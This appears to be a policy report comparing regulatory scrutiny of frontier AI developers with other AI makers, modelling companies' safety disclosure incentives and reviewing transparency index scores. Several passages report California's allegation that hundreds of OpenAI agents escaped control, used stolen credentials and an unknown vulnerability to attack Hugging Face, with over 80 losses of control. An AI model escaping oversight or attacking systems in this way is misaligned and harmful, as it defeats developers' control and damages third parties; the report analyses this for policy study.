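| | Large frontier developer | Smaller general-purpose developer | Maker of an AI medical device | Maker of an AI hiring tool |
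|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before sale | None | None | FDA clearance or approval for most diagnostic software | None |
| Risk assessment | Compulsory in the EU and California | Not compulsory under either law | Compulsory | Compulsory in the EU once the postponed duties begin |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office and California | None under either law | To the FDA | To EU authorities once the postponed duties begin |
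| Outside check | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | None | FDA review and inspections | Yearly bias audit in New York City, which the employer must have |

### Number and depth of examinations

Regulators have questioned frontier developers more than other AI companies, and governments have begun to sue one of them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and British Columbia in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm. On 16 November, California became the eleventh government to sue OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

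Measured by product reviews, frontier developers face less oversight than makers of specialised products. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, far more than the number of public inquiries into frontier developers. Companies routinely apply for these reviews, so they are weak evidence of whom regulators single out, but they do show that officials examine specialised products much more systematically.

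The FDA's reviewers also tend to learn more, because a company that withholds evidence cannot sell its product. California has learned less from OpenAI. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. The European Commission had only sent written questions by early December, according to Bloomberg. No regulator has announced using legal powers to test a frontier model without the developer's agreement.

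The Commission's first requests for information about safety reached a large share of frontier developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first requests on 24 August and that about 10 developers received the ones on safety. Epoch AI had identified 12 developers with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Thousands of companies build products on such models, and no AI regulator questions nearly as large a share of those companies.

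### Penalties under older laws

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that it accused of using AI to deceive people. One sold an "AI Lawyer" service, another promoted a tool that could write fake reviews, and several promised easy income from online shops. *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen further cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. *One Year In, FTC’s “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (Benesch, 2025) notes that the campaign continued after the change of administration.

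Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* lists FTC settlements with DoNotPay, Evolv, Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI. DoNotPay, which sold an "AI Lawyer", had to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but in independent tests it was 53 percent accurate on general text. The proposed settlement with Air AI includes an $18 million judgment, but the company could not afford it and its operators would pay only $50,000, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The FTC also withdrew its order against a review-writing tool. BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* links this reversal to the new administration's AI policy.

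None of the five companies trained a frontier model, and some barely developed AI. The FTC could have brought similar cases over false claims about any other product. Proving that an accuracy figure is false is also much easier than proving that a developer failed to contain a dangerous model, which may explain why the agency has finished so many of these cases while its inquiries into frontier developers continue.

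European privacy authorities have fined both small and large developers. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company appealed, three times what it fined Luka, the maker of Replika. But the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, a small American company that sells facial recognition to police, €30.5 million in 2024, after Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022.

California regulators also penalize small companies. The state's privacy agency fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa data broker that does not develop AI, $116,490 in August 2026. National Law Review's *A Handful of Opt-Outs and a Six-Figure Fine* (2026) reports that only a handful of people had submitted the opt-out requests at issue.

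The largest penalties have gone to frontier developers that also run other big businesses, such as Google and Meta, and neither company was penalized for training or testing a dangerous model. France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in 2024, partly because the company had used news publishers' content for its Bard chatbot without telling them. According to Newsroom America, states won $942 million from Meta with the kind of consumer protection claims that states are now making against OpenAI.

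### Penalties under frontier AI laws

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine against a frontier developer under a law written for frontier AI. The Commission was still assessing answers, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, but California sued OpenAI under older laws. The complaint's cover page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, so the case may still involve SB 53.

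California said the Hugging Face attack, the summer's best-known incident, did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it results in death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack hurt anyone.

The choice of law also changes the possible penalty. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations and held both named OpenAI companies liable, they would owe $400,000 altogether. If it counted a million misled users instead, they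 would owe $5 billion. (Both totals are illustrations.)

### Why raw counts mislead

OpenAI would probably have a longer record than a small developer even if regulators treated them the same way. It has far more users who can complain, it sells more products, and journalists follow it closely. It also reports many of its own failures. OpenAI supplied California's figure of more than 80 losses of control, and IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

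Dividing by size can reverse a ranking. All the numbers in the first three rows of this table are invented for illustration.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 12 | 2 |
| Users | 600 million | 4 million |
| Annual revenue | $30 billion | $100 million |
| Examinations per 10 million users | 0.2 | 5 |
| Examinations per $1 billion of revenue | 0.4 | 20 |

Developer A has faced six times as many examinations as Developer B, but Developer B has faced 25 times as many per user and 50 times as many relative to revenue.

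It makes sense to count harms to customers, such as bad medical advice, per user. This works poorly for accidents during testing, because a model can escape and attack another company before it has any users. Counting those accidents per dangerous test would be more useful, but developers do not publish how many of these tests they run.

### Concentration on the most dangerous models

Supporters of frontier laws think the heaviest duties should fall on developers whose models could do the most damage. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because a hiring tool can treat thousands of applicants unfairly but cannot carry out such an attack. California alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for about two and a half days, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials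 and a previously unknown vulnerability.

The theory explains examinations less well than duties. Ten of the 11 government suits against OpenAI were filed before California's. The eight filed in October mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on teenagers and vulnerable adults, and much weaker models can cause similar harm. Replika, which Italy penalised over risks to children, was far behind the frontier. Much of the scrutiny of frontier developers is therefore ordinary consumer protection applied to companies with very popular products.

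### Fairness to leading developers

In a statement, OpenAI complains that California's suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a point, since California has not sued Anthropic, Google or Meta over the incidents they had that summer.

Regulators have also scrutinized other companies, though. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also mentions the state's inquiry into xAI and a letter to 12 leading AI companies about chatbots and children. The EU and the FTC have questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI. California also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has ruled on these allegations,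 which are specific to OpenAI, but if one accepts them, the state had a good reason to treat OpenAI differently.

Investors in small companies worry that oversight burdens small developers more than large ones. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller describes start-ups of about seven people, mostly computer scientists with no legal training. He argues that writing one impact report would slow such a team substantially, while Google or Meta could hire many lawyers. This is plausible, because a report takes a much larger share of a small company's time. But SB 53 exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its most demanding duties.

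a16z replies that one company reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees, so a young start-up could soon have the same duties as Google. It's a weak example of hardship, since a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers.

### Whether regulation protects the leaders from rivals

A large company can benefit from a costly rule if its rivals find the rule even harder to afford. OpenAI's recent behaviour has made people suspect this motive. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged Governor Newsom to avoid state requirements that duplicated or conflicted with other rules, and it lobbied against SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that a year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to make the law stricter. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing and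 to strengthen cybersecurity throughout.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had already introduced similar safeguards, at what it called "great cost", so the change would have imposed that expense on its rivals too. A company can want a rule both because it burdens rivals and because it is needed, and OpenAI's request alone does not show which reasons it had.

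The wider record gives only limited support to the theory that leading developers want expensive rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, while OpenAI opposed it. If leading developers had all wanted such rules, they should have welcomed compulsory outside evaluations, but CSIS found that legislators in New York and California removed those requirements amid industry opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53.

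California and New York exempt small developers from the heaviest duties in their AI laws, which makes it less convincing that big developers support regulation to burden small competitors. A simpler explanation is that big developers accept rules that resemble what they already do. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

### Staffing and the case that oversight is too light

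The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety. If they all supervised the 12 developers in Epoch AI's count, there would be more than three officials per developer. The FDA's device centre has well over a thousand staff but oversees many thousands of manufacturers, so it has fewer than one employee per manufacturer.

The comparison overstates the AI Office's capacity, because its staff have other work and a frontier model takes far more effort to understand than most devices. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. State enforcement also takes many people. California's complaint against OpenAI alone lists eight lawyers besides the Attorney General.

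The EU's maximum fines are also lower for general-purpose models than for several other digital products. The cap is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with 4 percent under EU privacy law and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, according to Christoph. Companies that break the new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images can be fined 7 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Even 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the low cap matters less than whether the Commission is willing and able to impose a fine.

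Frontier developers face lighter oversight than makers of medical devices. Whether it is too light for the risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

The lack of fines so far is weaker evidence, because cases can take years. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. By December 2026, it had been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models for only four months.

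## What economic theory predicts about disclosure under expected oversight

A developer may change what it publishes because it expects questions or penalties later, even though no regulator has yet fined a developer under a law written for frontier AI. Economists have studied similar choices since the late 1970s, mostly in companies that sell products or shares. Their models predict more disclosure when staying silent would hurt a company, and less when outsiders can use its statements against it. Oversight of AI developers can have both effects.

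### Unravelling

Under some conditions, a company will publish everything it knows even if no law requires it to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with the example of a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many. The seller can say nothing or make a vague statement, but cannot lie. A buyer who hears that the box holds at least six apples concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does better by stating the true number.

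Suppose AI developers have safety results between 0 and 100, with every result equally likely and higher results meaning safer models. If nobody publishes, outsiders expect a result of 50 from each developer. Developers with results above 50 then have a reason to publish, so outsiders expect an average of 25 from the rest. Those above 25 publish next, which lowers the expectation to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

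For this to work, companies must tell the truth and be able to publish for free, and outsiders must know that the companies have the information and be able to check their statements at no cost. Under these conditions, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying. California's SB 53 contains both, so its duty to publish matters only to the extent that these conditions fail.

The assumption that disclosures can be verified fails for many safety claims. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't verify because "best" is too vague. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously has the same problem. Precise results can be hard to check too. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that regulators often see only how a model behaves on a limited set of tests,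 and that a model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

When buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty. A carmaker, for example, can promise to pay if a car breaks down, and buyers will treat a partial warranty as a bad sign. In California, a safety framework works a little like a warranty, because the state can fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework. But it is a poor warranty, because the fine goes to the state rather than the people harmed, and even the maximum fine is tiny compared with the damage the law is meant to prevent.

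In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result using a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator assumes the worst about whatever is missing and the firm discloses everything. The second condition is hard to meet because the regulator must know both that the published results are true and that the firm has no others.

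Milgrom also considers readers who can absorb only a few facts, and finds that the firm reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 50 independent tests, with scores equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and readers can absorb five. The best five scores will average about 94, although all 50 average about 50. Readers in the model correct for this selection because they know how many tests there were and assume that every unreported score is no better than the worst reported one. Readers who don't know the number of tests can't make this correction.

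### Why companies stay silent

Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the help it gives competitors. Companies then publish only if their news is good enough to justify the cost. Outsiders can no longer treat silence as the worst possible news, because a company with a mediocre result might also stay silent to avoid the cost. Richardson's later note on the same models, also titled *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), explains that the minimum result worth publishing rises with the cost. This minimum falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. More reliable safety tests should therefore lead to more disclosure.

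Disclosure has several drawbacks for AI developers. Their staff must write and check the documents, and the details may help a competitor or an attacker. Published details can also cause legal trouble, as happened to OpenAI when state attorneys general quoted its account of its own tests.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect future earnings. He argues that investors don't always know whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a version in which a product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a poor result says nothing, and buyers can't tell whether the result was poor or inconclusive.

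Even a small chance that a developer has no result can protect many others. Suppose that publishing is free and that a share p of developers have no safety result. With results spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers that do have a result publish it if it exceeds

t = 100√p / (1 + √p)

If one developer in 16 has no result, t is 20, so a fifth of the developers with results, those below 20, hide them. Outsiders expect a silent developer to score as high as 20 because some silent developers have run no tests and might be quite safe.

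A legal duty to test removes this excuse, since outsiders then know that a silent developer has results. A duty to publish any results, without a duty to test, could make matters worse, because a developer that fears a bad result could choose not to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse.

### A worked example

In a simple model, a developer has a safety result r, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The burden of publishing it is c, and the expected burden of inspection if the developer stays silent is k. Both are measured in the same units as r, so a burden of 10 is as bad for the developer as a 10-point fall in outsiders' estimate of its safety.

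A developer that publishes ends up with r − c. A silent developer ends up with the average result that outsiders expect from silent developers, minus k. Publishing becomes more attractive as r rises, so there is a threshold t above which developers publish. The silent ones have results between 0 and t, with an average of t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2 − k

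t = 2(c − k)

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the standard version of this condition, which omits the inspection cost. The table shows how the outcome changes with the two costs.

| Situation | c | k | Share of developers silent | Average published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing has an ordinary cost | 10 | 0 | 20% | 60 |
| Silence also attracts inspection | 10 | 8 | 4% | 52 |
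| Publishing also adds 15 in expected liability | 25 | 0 | 50% | 75 |
| Both inspection and liability | 25 | 8 | 34% | 67 |

In the first row, a developer with a result of 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes. It also ends up with 10 if it stays silent, because outsiders then expect a result of 10.

Liability leads the developers with the weakest results to stop publishing, which raises the average published result from 60 to 75 without making any model safer. A researcher who looked only at published scores could easily mistake this increase for an improvement in safety.

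The formula holds while c − k is between 0 and 50. If inspection costs at least as much as publishing, every developer publishes, and if publishing costs at least 50 more than inspection, none does. Between those limits, disclosure depends only on the difference between the two costs, so a law that raised both by the same amount would not change it.

The model assumes that developers know their results, cannot lie, and publish either the whole result or nothing. It also assumes that outsiders know both costs, the range of possible results, and that every developer has a result. The costs are the same for every result, which is unrealistic because a bad result probably brings more liability than a good one. But the outcome can be the same when liability varies. If expected liability fell steadily from 30 for a result of 0 to nothing for a result of 100, it would still be 15 at the threshold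 of 50, and half of the developers would still stay silent.

Outside testing can have the opposite effect to inspection, reducing disclosure, if silence carries no penalty. In the first row, if outsiders have a 50 percent chance of discovering a silent developer's result, the threshold rises from 20 to 40. The best of the silent developers have better results than outsiders assume, and discovery corrects this impression for free. Ebert and Schneider (2017) note that if getting caught only reveals a company's true value, the company is no worse off than if it had disclosed. But they also describe a model by Jung and Kwon (1988) in which managers who fear an unfavourable outside report disclose anything slightly better. Independent tests of AI models could therefore increase or reduce voluntary disclosure, depending on what outsiders are likely to find and whether they penalise concealment.

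Developers as a group would prefer that nobody published. Smith notes that disclosure doesn't change a company's value on average, so the cost of disclosing is a pure loss to the company. In the first row of the table, outsiders' average estimate is 50 whether or not anyone publishes, but 80 percent of developers pay 10 to publish, an average loss of 8 per developer. The public may still gain a great deal from learning which models are dangerous.

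These models don't easily explain why managers often publish bad news about their companies. Smith suggests that managers may fear lawsuits over a delay or want a reputation for being open. Either motive could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents in July 2026. In some versions of Dye's model, a company's general reputation has no effect on how often it discloses, because outsiders already take it into account. Disclosure depends on whether the new result is better or worse than outsiders expected.

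Regulators have so far given developers reasons to avoid both silence and disclosure. The European Commission questioned companies without training-data summaries, but it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after both had disclosed incidents. If other developers conclude that disclosing an incident leads to an investigation, the model predicts that they will publish less.

### Acting before a law passes

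A company may also disclose voluntarily to make a new law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) assumes that people who want a stricter law must first pay to organise and campaign for it. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the remaining gains from a law would not justify its cost. The paper applies this theory to pollution and tests it with data on toxic chemicals.

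Suppose a disclosure law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. Without voluntary action, the public gains 70 by campaigning. If developers voluntarily publish documents worth 71, a law would add only 29, so a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The developers avoid the remaining disclosures the law would have required, which are perhaps the most expensive, and the public gains 71 instead of 70. This result holds only if the public can judge what the documents are worth. If the documents look more useful than they are, developers could prevent a law while disclosing very little.

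The model predicts the most voluntary disclosure when a law is a real possibility but not certain. Once legislators pass the law, developers no longer have a motive to disclose in order to prevent it, though they may prepare early to comply. If a bill fails and nobody expects another, they have less reason to keep disclosing. Each developer would also prefer that the others do the disclosing, since all of them benefit if no law passes. Joint promises, such as those made at the 2024 Seoul summit, may reduce this free-riding.

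Innes and Sam (2008) describe a related motive under existing law, in which companies reduce pollution voluntarily so that regulators inspect them less often. The EU's Code of Practice offers a similar reward, since companies that sign it can expect fewer questions.

### Political costs

Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, argue that managers sometimes choose accounting methods that make profits look smaller, because high profits can attract politicians who want to tax, regulate or break up a company. They expect this mainly in large companies, which attract the most political attention.

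For AI developers, the corresponding figures are compute, capability and user numbers. A developer can leave its training compute out of a system card, or describe a dangerous capability as less advanced than its tests suggest. The incentive to omit or understate these figures should be strongest near a legal threshold. A developer whose model used 100 times the compute threshold has little to gain from hiding the exact number.

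Developers also want investors and customers to know how capable their models are, but they may not want to attract regulators, so they might publish high scores for coding and much less about hacking. Smith summarises a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which very good news can prompt an outsider to do something that harms the company, so the company may disclose only moderate values. A developer could similarly disclose capabilities that would attract customers but withhold those impressive enough to concern a regulator.

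If a developer says nothing about its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the theory of unravelling suggests that the results were bad. But the theory of political costs suggests that the developer might have left out good results too, to avoid drawing attention to the subject.

### Self-reporting and inspection by past record

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains how a regulator can get companies to report their own violations. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the regulator detects 10 percent of violations. A company that stays silent expects to pay $100,000. If the fine for a self-reported violation is slightly lower than that, the company will report it. The law deters violations almost as well as before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that report themselves.

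The discount is less effective if a report exposes the company to other claims. Suppose that any violation that comes to light also leads to $50,000 in private lawsuits. Staying silent then costs the company $105,000 on average, so it will report only if the regulator's fine is below $55,000. If the lawsuits cost $120,000, the company will stay silent even if the regulator waives the fine, because reporting would cost $120,000 and silence an average of $112,000. Leniency from one regulator is therefore of limited value to AI developers, which may also face claims from state attorneys general and the people harmed. California reduces this problem by keeping incident reports confidential, but the public then learns less from them.

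Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, asks why companies often complied with pollution law even though inspections were rare and fines were low. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects companies with good records and often inspects those with bad ones. A company caught breaking the rules moves into the frequently inspected group and can leave it by passing later inspections.

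Suppose compliance costs 10 a year, the fine is 12, and the regulator inspects half of the closely watched companies each year. The expected fine is only 6 a year, so a company that considers only the coming year will break the rules. But a company that complies will pass an inspection and leave the closely watched group after two years on average, at a total cost of 20, while one that keeps breaking the rules pays an average of 6 a year indefinitely. Complying therefore costs less in the long run, unless the company expects to close soon or to be caught again soon after leaving the group. The regulator gets more compliance from the same number of inspectors by concentrating them on companies with bad records.

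If regulators watch companies with past violations more closely, but learn of violations mainly from companies' own reports, an honest report can bring a company more scrutiny while a less honest competitor keeps its good record. This targeting encourages candour only if regulators treat a company that reported a failure better than one that hid it.

### A model in which weak safety rules reduce safety

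Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how a minimum safety standard affects two companies that share the revenue from an AI product. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can spend money on safety, and the model's developer does so first.

In the paper's simplest example, if the model's developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4, the developer can spend nothing on safety because it knows the specialist must meet the requirement anyway. The specialist then adds only the required 0.4, so final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer earns more than before, while the specialist earns much less.

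The effect depends on who must meet the standard. If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the final product to reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company would invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law gives them that assurance. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could be why some companies ask for regulation. It is another possible explanation for OpenAI's request for a stricter law in California.

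Neither company in the economic model decides what to publish, so the model doesn't imply that a weak disclosure law would reduce disclosure. It predicts harm from weak rules only when the specialist alone must meet them, whereas SB 53 and the EU's duties for systemic risk mainly apply to companies that train the underlying AI models. Disclosure could still fall in a similar way. For example, if hospitals had to publish tests of an AI product, its developer might publish fewer of its own. Testing this would require a model in which companies decide what to publish.

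### Predictions about published documents

These theories make predictions that researchers can check in documents and their earlier versions:

- If regulators start questioning companies that have not published a required document, fewer documents should be missing. The average published safety score should also get worse, as developers with weaker results begin to publish.
- If a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, later versions should contain fewer named tests, deadlines and numerical limits.
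- When readers know that a developer ran a test, its system card should usually give the result. If the result is missing, later evidence should more often turn out to be unfavourable.
- If developers choose results for readers with limited time, the scores in a system card's summary should be better than those in its appendices.
- Voluntary safety documents should appear more often while legislators are seriously considering a bill, and should cover many of the topics in it. Updates should slow down if the bill fails and no other is likely.
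- Developers close to a compute threshold should leave out training compute or token counts more often than developers far above or below it.
- If regulators treat companies that report their own failures more leniently, system cards should describe more incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed. If reports lead mainly to investigations and lawsuits, they should describe fewer.

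## What repeated scoring of company disclosures shows

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have used fixed lists of questions to score what AI developers publish. Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. The scores offer little evidence that companies disclose more overall when regulators pay them more attention, although the largest developers score higher on questions about safety.

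### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest series is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much compute it used for the final training run.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition. Its indicators include 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Each company could then correct or add to its answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

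The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Much of the 2024 rise came from that request, because the companies responded by releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The 2025 drop in scores is harder to interpret because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have.

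The list of companies changed too. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall figure. The choice of model also affected scores. Mistral lost 37 points after the researchers replaced an open-weight model with a closed one.

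The unchanged indicators give clearer evidence that some companies now disclose less. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74 percent to 30 percent in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

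| Company | Main customers | Score, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Compute indicators met | Risk indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | +31 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | +16 | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | 22% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | −5 | 0% | 60% |
| Google | Both | 41 | −6 | 11% | 20% |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | −2 | 11% | 40% |
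| OpenAI | Both | 35 | −14 | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | New | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | −29 | 22% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | New | 11% | 0% |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | −37 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Both | 14 | New | 11% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | New | 0% | 0% |

The text of the 2025 paper gives two scores each for Anthropic and Meta. The table uses 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta because only these scores produce the published average.

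### Exposure to regulators and customer demand

The scores give little sign that attention from regulators makes companies more open. OpenAI's score fell from 48 in 2023 to 35 in 2025, even though Italy's data protection authority and the FTC had both begun examining it by July 2023. None of the best-known examinations involved IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the three companies with the highest scores.

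Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large developers, and all five score between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Regulators could contribute to this pattern, since companies attract questions if they say nothing and take on legal risk if they say a lot, but press coverage could explain it equally well. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

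Companies' scores also vary by subject, which the total doesn't show. OpenAI and Anthropic each meet three of the five risk indicators but none of the nine compute indicators. AI21 Labs meets as many risk indicators, and only IBM meets more. AI regulators mostly ask about safety, so expected oversight might raise risk scores without affecting the rest. But Google and Meta, which regulators also watch closely, meet only one risk indicator each.

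Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their models, but only four published risk evaluations. This gap fits the theory that liability discourages disclosure, because evidence of risk can help someone sue a developer. But good capability results also help sell a model, and the index cannot show how much of the gap liability explains.

The compute scores count against the version of the political-cost theory that predicts the most secrecy near a legal threshold. The developers whose models probably used the most compute disclose the least about it. xAI meets only one of the nine compute indicators, even though Grok-3 is far above the EU threshold. Google says it withholds its figures because they could help competitors work out its methods, a reason that would apply however far a model is from a threshold.

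Wan and colleagues suggest customer demand as an explanation for the high scores. They class a company as business-focused if it lets other developers use its model through a programming interface but has no consumer app on Google Play. The four business-focused companies average 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer-focused companies average 22.5. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data and safety tests, which few people do before they use a chatbot.

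Effort explains only part of the gap. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, and companies that did so averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. However, Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36.

Customer demand also doesn't easily explain some cases. Amazon counts as business-focused but scores 39, and one company that declined to take part said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. IBM and Writer may also have less to lose by disclosing. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million in total, and Writer estimates $7 million to $8 million for its own, so the details would be worth little to a rival at the frontier.

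Customer demand still fits the ranking better than exposure to regulators does. But 13 companies are too few to tell whether the top scorers disclose more because customers want it or because the secrets they give away are worth less commercially.

### Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that signed all or part of the Code score 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. Most of this gap comes from IBM. Without IBM, the signatories average about 38 and the non-signatories about 34.

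Wan and colleagues do not credit the Code with raising scores, because the EU published it midway through their work and could not yet impose penalties. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code and leads the index. The researchers expected the training-data summaries required by the AI Act to raise scores from 2026, and they had aligned several indicators with the official template. That prediction is still untested, as the 2025 edition was the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results on 13 October 2026.

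### Promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the eight commitments of 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted directly from the text, and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple did not sign until July 2024.

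The early signatories had longer to act, which may explain their higher scores, though both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business already matched the commitments more closely. Six of its seven members also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer.

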